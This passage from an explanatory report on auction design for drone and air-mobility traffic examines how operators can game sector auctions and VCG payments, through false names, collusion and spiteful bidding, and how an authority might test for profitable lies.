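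Dynamic VCG is hard to run because the authority needs the best decision for every situation that could arise. Ten vertiports with four pads each have almost 10 million possible combinations of parked-aircraft counts, before including requests and their values. Parkes, Singh and Yanovsky note in *Approximately Efficient Online Mechanism Design* that the full problem is too large to solve in practice. The authority therefore has to approximate, which may again make lying profitable.

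*Auctions with Dynamic Populations* (Said, 2012) shows that a series of ascending auctions can produce the same outcomes as dynamic VCG when buyers arrive over time. The authority then doesn't have to calculate VCG payments, but bidders have to forecast future competition to decide how much to bid.

### Auctions held sector by sector

An authority can avoid long forecasts by auctioning only each aircraft's next move. *Traffic management protocols for advanced air mobility* (Chin, Qin and colleagues, 2023) develops and simulates this approach, building on *Cost-Aware Congestion Management Protocols for Advanced Air Mobility* (Qin and Balakrishnan, 2022). The protocol divides the airspace into hexagonal sectors that each hold one aircraft, and time into 30-second steps. An operator reveals only an aircraft's present sector and the next one it wants, so its destination stays private. When several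 aircraft form a cycle, each wanting the sector that the next one occupies, they all move at once. An auction settles the remaining conflicts.

In the simpler auction, only the aircraft next to the contested sector bid, not those waiting behind them, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The other version adds up the bids in each queue. The queue with the highest total moves forward and pays the second-highest total, which its aircraft share in proportion to their bids. In one example, two aircraft in a queue bid 2 and 6, and the next-highest queue bids 7 in total, so the two pay 1.75 and 5.25.

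Chin and colleagues simulated four traffic patterns in which 100 to 150 aircraft crossed 169 sectors and all bid honestly. The queue auction caused slightly more delay than always letting the longest queue go first. But it did better when they weighted each aircraft's delay by its cost, and it spread those costs more evenly.

Real operators might not bid their true values, because the queue auction is not incentive compatible, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, the aircraft that bid 2 could bid 1.01 instead. Its queue would still win, with a total of 7.01, and it would pay about 1.01 instead of 1.75. The other aircraft could bid 5.01 and save about 0.25. But if both lower their bids, their total is 6.02, and they lose to a queue that gains less from moving.

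The simpler auction is truthful for a single move but not for a whole route. As with the separate intersection auctions described earlier, a flight that may be held up later can gain by bidding less than a move's immediate value to it. A flight can also gain by bidding more than that value. Suppose each step of delay costs a flight 5, and waiting now would put it behind three high bidders at the next sector. Waiting would then delay it by four steps instead of one, so it should bid up to 20.

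The authority could look for flights whose bids change along the route, although an honest operator's costs can also change as a deadline approaches. Auctioning whole routes would remove the problem, but operators would have to disclose their destinations, and the authority would again face an allocation problem that may take too long to solve.

*OMCoRP* (Das, Nath and Saha, 2021) runs a VCG auction for ground robots at every intersection in every time step. Each intersection is a small roundabout with a local manager, which collects bids from the robots in or next to the roundabout. The manager chooses the moves with the highest total value but always leaves one cell empty, because a full roundabout can lock up. It then divides the payments equally among the robots elsewhere.

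The auctions are fast, and they got every robot to its destination even in tests with 500 robots. An exact planner finished within 20 minutes in only 35 percent of trials with 50 robots and in none with 100. But in the auctions, robots stop at each intersection to wait for a decision, which a drone that can't hover couldn't do.

Das and colleagues argue that their method avoids the problems of repeated VCG auctions because two robots that compete at an intersection don't compete there again, so neither can use what it has learned about the other. But bidding honestly can be a mistake even if a robot never meets the same rival twice, because winning now can change which rivals it meets next. Their proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers each time step separately.

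The refunds give large companies another way to gain. Suppose a company owns half of the robots that share the payments. It values a move at 6, and a rival bids 10. The company can outbid the rival, pay 10, get 5 back and gain 1. The authority could exclude the company's robots from sharing in payments the company makes, but only if it knows which robots the company owns.

### One operator under several names

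Seuken and colleagues include false names in what designers of drone markets should check. Suppose an authority sells two adjacent sectors with VCG payments. One operator needs both and values the pair at 10. A rival also needs both but values the pair at 8, so it loses if it bids honestly. It can instead register as two operators that each bid 8 for one sector, and they win because their bids total 16.

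To set each false name's payment, the authority subtracts the 8 that the other bidders now get from the 10 they could have had without that name, so each name pays 2. The rival gets both sectors for 4 and gains 4, and welfare is 8 instead of 10. The payments are too low because the authority counts the other false bid as a real operator's gain. If each name offered 10, the rival would pay nothing.

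Splitting into two bidders doesn't always benefit an operator. In the earlier sale of two identical windows, operator A would have paid 10 as two bidders but only 5 as one. Splitting works here because the honest operator gets no value from one sector without the other. Most routes cross several sectors, so this situation is common in airspace.

To guard against false identities, the authority can require every bidder to register a legal identity and an aircraft serial number, and can look for shared owners or bank accounts. A carefully separated front company might still pass, and stricter checks would also burden hobby pilots. A registration fee would have to exceed 8 to deter a company from bidding under a second name in a single auction, which is more than some small flights are worth. Even a fee that high would barely deter a company that paid it once and used the second name in 1,000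 auctions.

Alternatively, the authority could sell the two sectors only as a pair. But if two operators each needed a different sector and valued it at 7, neither could buy just that sector. The pair would go to the operator that values both at 10, although the other two would have gained 14 between them.

### Operators that bid together

Two separate companies can do the same thing by agreement. Suppose each wants a different one of the two sectors and values it at 3. Their honest bids total 6, so they lose to the operator that values the pair at 10. If both companies bid 10 instead, they win and pay nothing, and welfare falls from 10 to 6. If only one of them bid 10, it would pay 7 for a sector it values at 3. The agreement is easy to keep because neither company would gain by returning to an honest bid while the other still bids 10.

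The authority can't detect the agreement from the bids, because two honest operators with values of 10 would have bid the same. It can investigate companies that repeatedly win together and bid far more than such flights usually earn. Seuken and colleagues worry particularly about established companies coordinating against newcomers.

Core-selecting payments make this kind of collusion unprofitable. The authority raises the winners' payments until no losing group has offered more than the winners pay for the same space. In these examples, the winners must pay at least 10 in total. One way to raise the payments is to add the same amount to each winner's VCG payment.

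| Winners | VCG payments | Core-selecting payments |
|---|---|---|
| One operator under two names, values the pair at 8, bids 8 and 8 | 2 and 2, gains 4 | 5 and 5, loses 2 |
| Two colluders, value one sector each at 3, bid 10 and 10 | 0 and 0, gain 3 each | 5 and 5, lose 2 each |
| Two honest operators, value one sector each at 8, bid 8 and 8 | 2 and 2, gain 6 each | 5 and 5, gain 3 each |
| The same two, but the second bids 3 | 7 and 2, gain 1 and 6 | 7.50 and 2.50, gain 0.50 and 5.50 |

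The last two rows show the drawback of core-selecting payments. Under VCG, the second operator gains 6 whether it bids 8 or 3. Under core-selecting payments, bidding 3 instead of 8 raises its gain by 2.50, so the auction is no longer strategyproof. If both operators bid 3, their bids total 6, and they lose two sectors that they value at 16 in total to an operator that values them at 10.

Core-selecting payments also don't stop operators from agreeing not to compete. If only one of them bids, there may be no losing bid to raise the price. Chin and colleagues point out that an operator with several flights is in the same position as a group of colluders. A single payment for the whole fleet, as in the vertiport auction, solves that problem. To counter collusion between separate companies, the authority could set a minimum price, but the sector would then stay empty whenever no flight was worth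 that much.

### Booking or bidding to hurt a competitor

An operator may also accept a loss to harm a competitor. Seuken and colleagues give the example of an operator that takes costly detours to fill a piece of airspace and stop a competitor from flying. They cite research on similar behaviour in crewed aviation.

When booking is free, an operator can block a rival without flying. A cancellation fee makes this more expensive. In the corridor, the delivery firm gained 0.40 on average by booking early for an order that had a one-in-ten chance of coming. It would pay the fee nine times in ten, so a fee of 0.45 would be enough to make it wait. But if it booked only to drive the photographer out of business and expected to gain 100 from that, the fee would have to be above 100 to deter it.

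A fee of that size would also deter honest operators. Suppose the surveyor's flight is worth 28, and there is a 30 percent chance that wind will ground it. On average, the surveyor would gain 19.60 from flying but pay 30 in fees, so it wouldn't book. The authority could waive the fee for bad weather, but it would have to check each claim against the forecast and the drone's limits. It could also charge less for early cancellations, since others can still use a window released a week ahead.

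The delivery firm could avoid any cancellation fee by sending an empty drone, much as British Mediterranean flew an empty aircraft to keep its slot. The firm would owe a VCG payment even for an empty flight, but as in the earlier example, it would still pay 81 for the first window if driving the photographer away was worth 100 to it.

A spiteful operator can also raise a rival's VCG payment without winning. Suppose a window is worth 100 to the rival and 12 to the spiteful operator. If the spiteful operator bids 95, the rival pays 95 instead of 12. This is risky if the spiteful operator doesn't know the rival's bid. If the rival bids only 60, the spiteful operator wins and pays 60 for a window worth 12 to it.

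Public bids remove the risk in bidding falsely, because an operator can see its rivals' bids before choosing its own. Parkes describes a bidder that offers 1,000 instead of its true value of 60 only if it sees a particular bid from a rival. The authority should therefore keep bids secret until bidding closes. Keeping them secret afterwards would also stop operators from studying their rivals for the next auction, but operators would then have no way to check that their payments are correct.

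### Testing a mechanism with simulated lies

An authority can test a mechanism for profitable lies before adopting it. It creates simulated operators with known values and runs the mechanism on their honest reports. It then changes one operator's report, reruns the mechanism and uses that operator's true values to calculate how much it gains from the lie. The largest gain matters as well as the average, because real operators will look for the lies that work best.

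The test can find only the kinds of lies it includes. Chakrabarti and Dixit tried a single large exaggeration. A test of Parkes's corrected auction that changed only the reported values would find no profitable lies, even though A could save 20 by giving a false deadline. A thorough test would also vary filing times, deadlines and the number of names an operator uses.

Testing groups of operators takes far more computation than testing operators one at a time. With 50 operators and 100 possible lies each, testing every lie by a single operator on one simulated day takes 5,000 runs. Testing every combination of lies by every pair of operators takes 12.25 million.

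A mechanism is not strategyproof if even one lie is profitable, so finding any number of unprofitable lies doesn't prove that it is strategyproof. If 1,000 randomly chosen lies are all unprofitable, the authority can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.3 percent of lies chosen in the same way would be profitable. But operators don't choose their lies at random, and an operator that searches carefully may find a profitable one.

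Changing one report at a time also doesn't show what happens when everyone lies. In the queue auction, each of the two aircraft gains if it alone lowers its bid, but they lose the sector if both do. The authority could let all the simulated operators adjust their bids over many rounds, but the result would depend on how the authority assumed they learn.

Records from a working system are also weak evidence because they show what operators reported, not what they wanted. Some proposals for drone traffic call for monitoring operators for manipulation and correcting the rules afterwards. Seuken and colleagues call this approach flawed and compare it to school admissions. In many cities, parents have learned to rank first an attractive school that is also likely to accept their child. Most children then appear to get their first choice, even if the system works badly.

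A drone booking system could approve almost every request because operators have stopped asking for the paths they want. To detect this, the authority would have to compare a sample of requests with the customer orders and deadlines behind them, but operators may not want to share that information.
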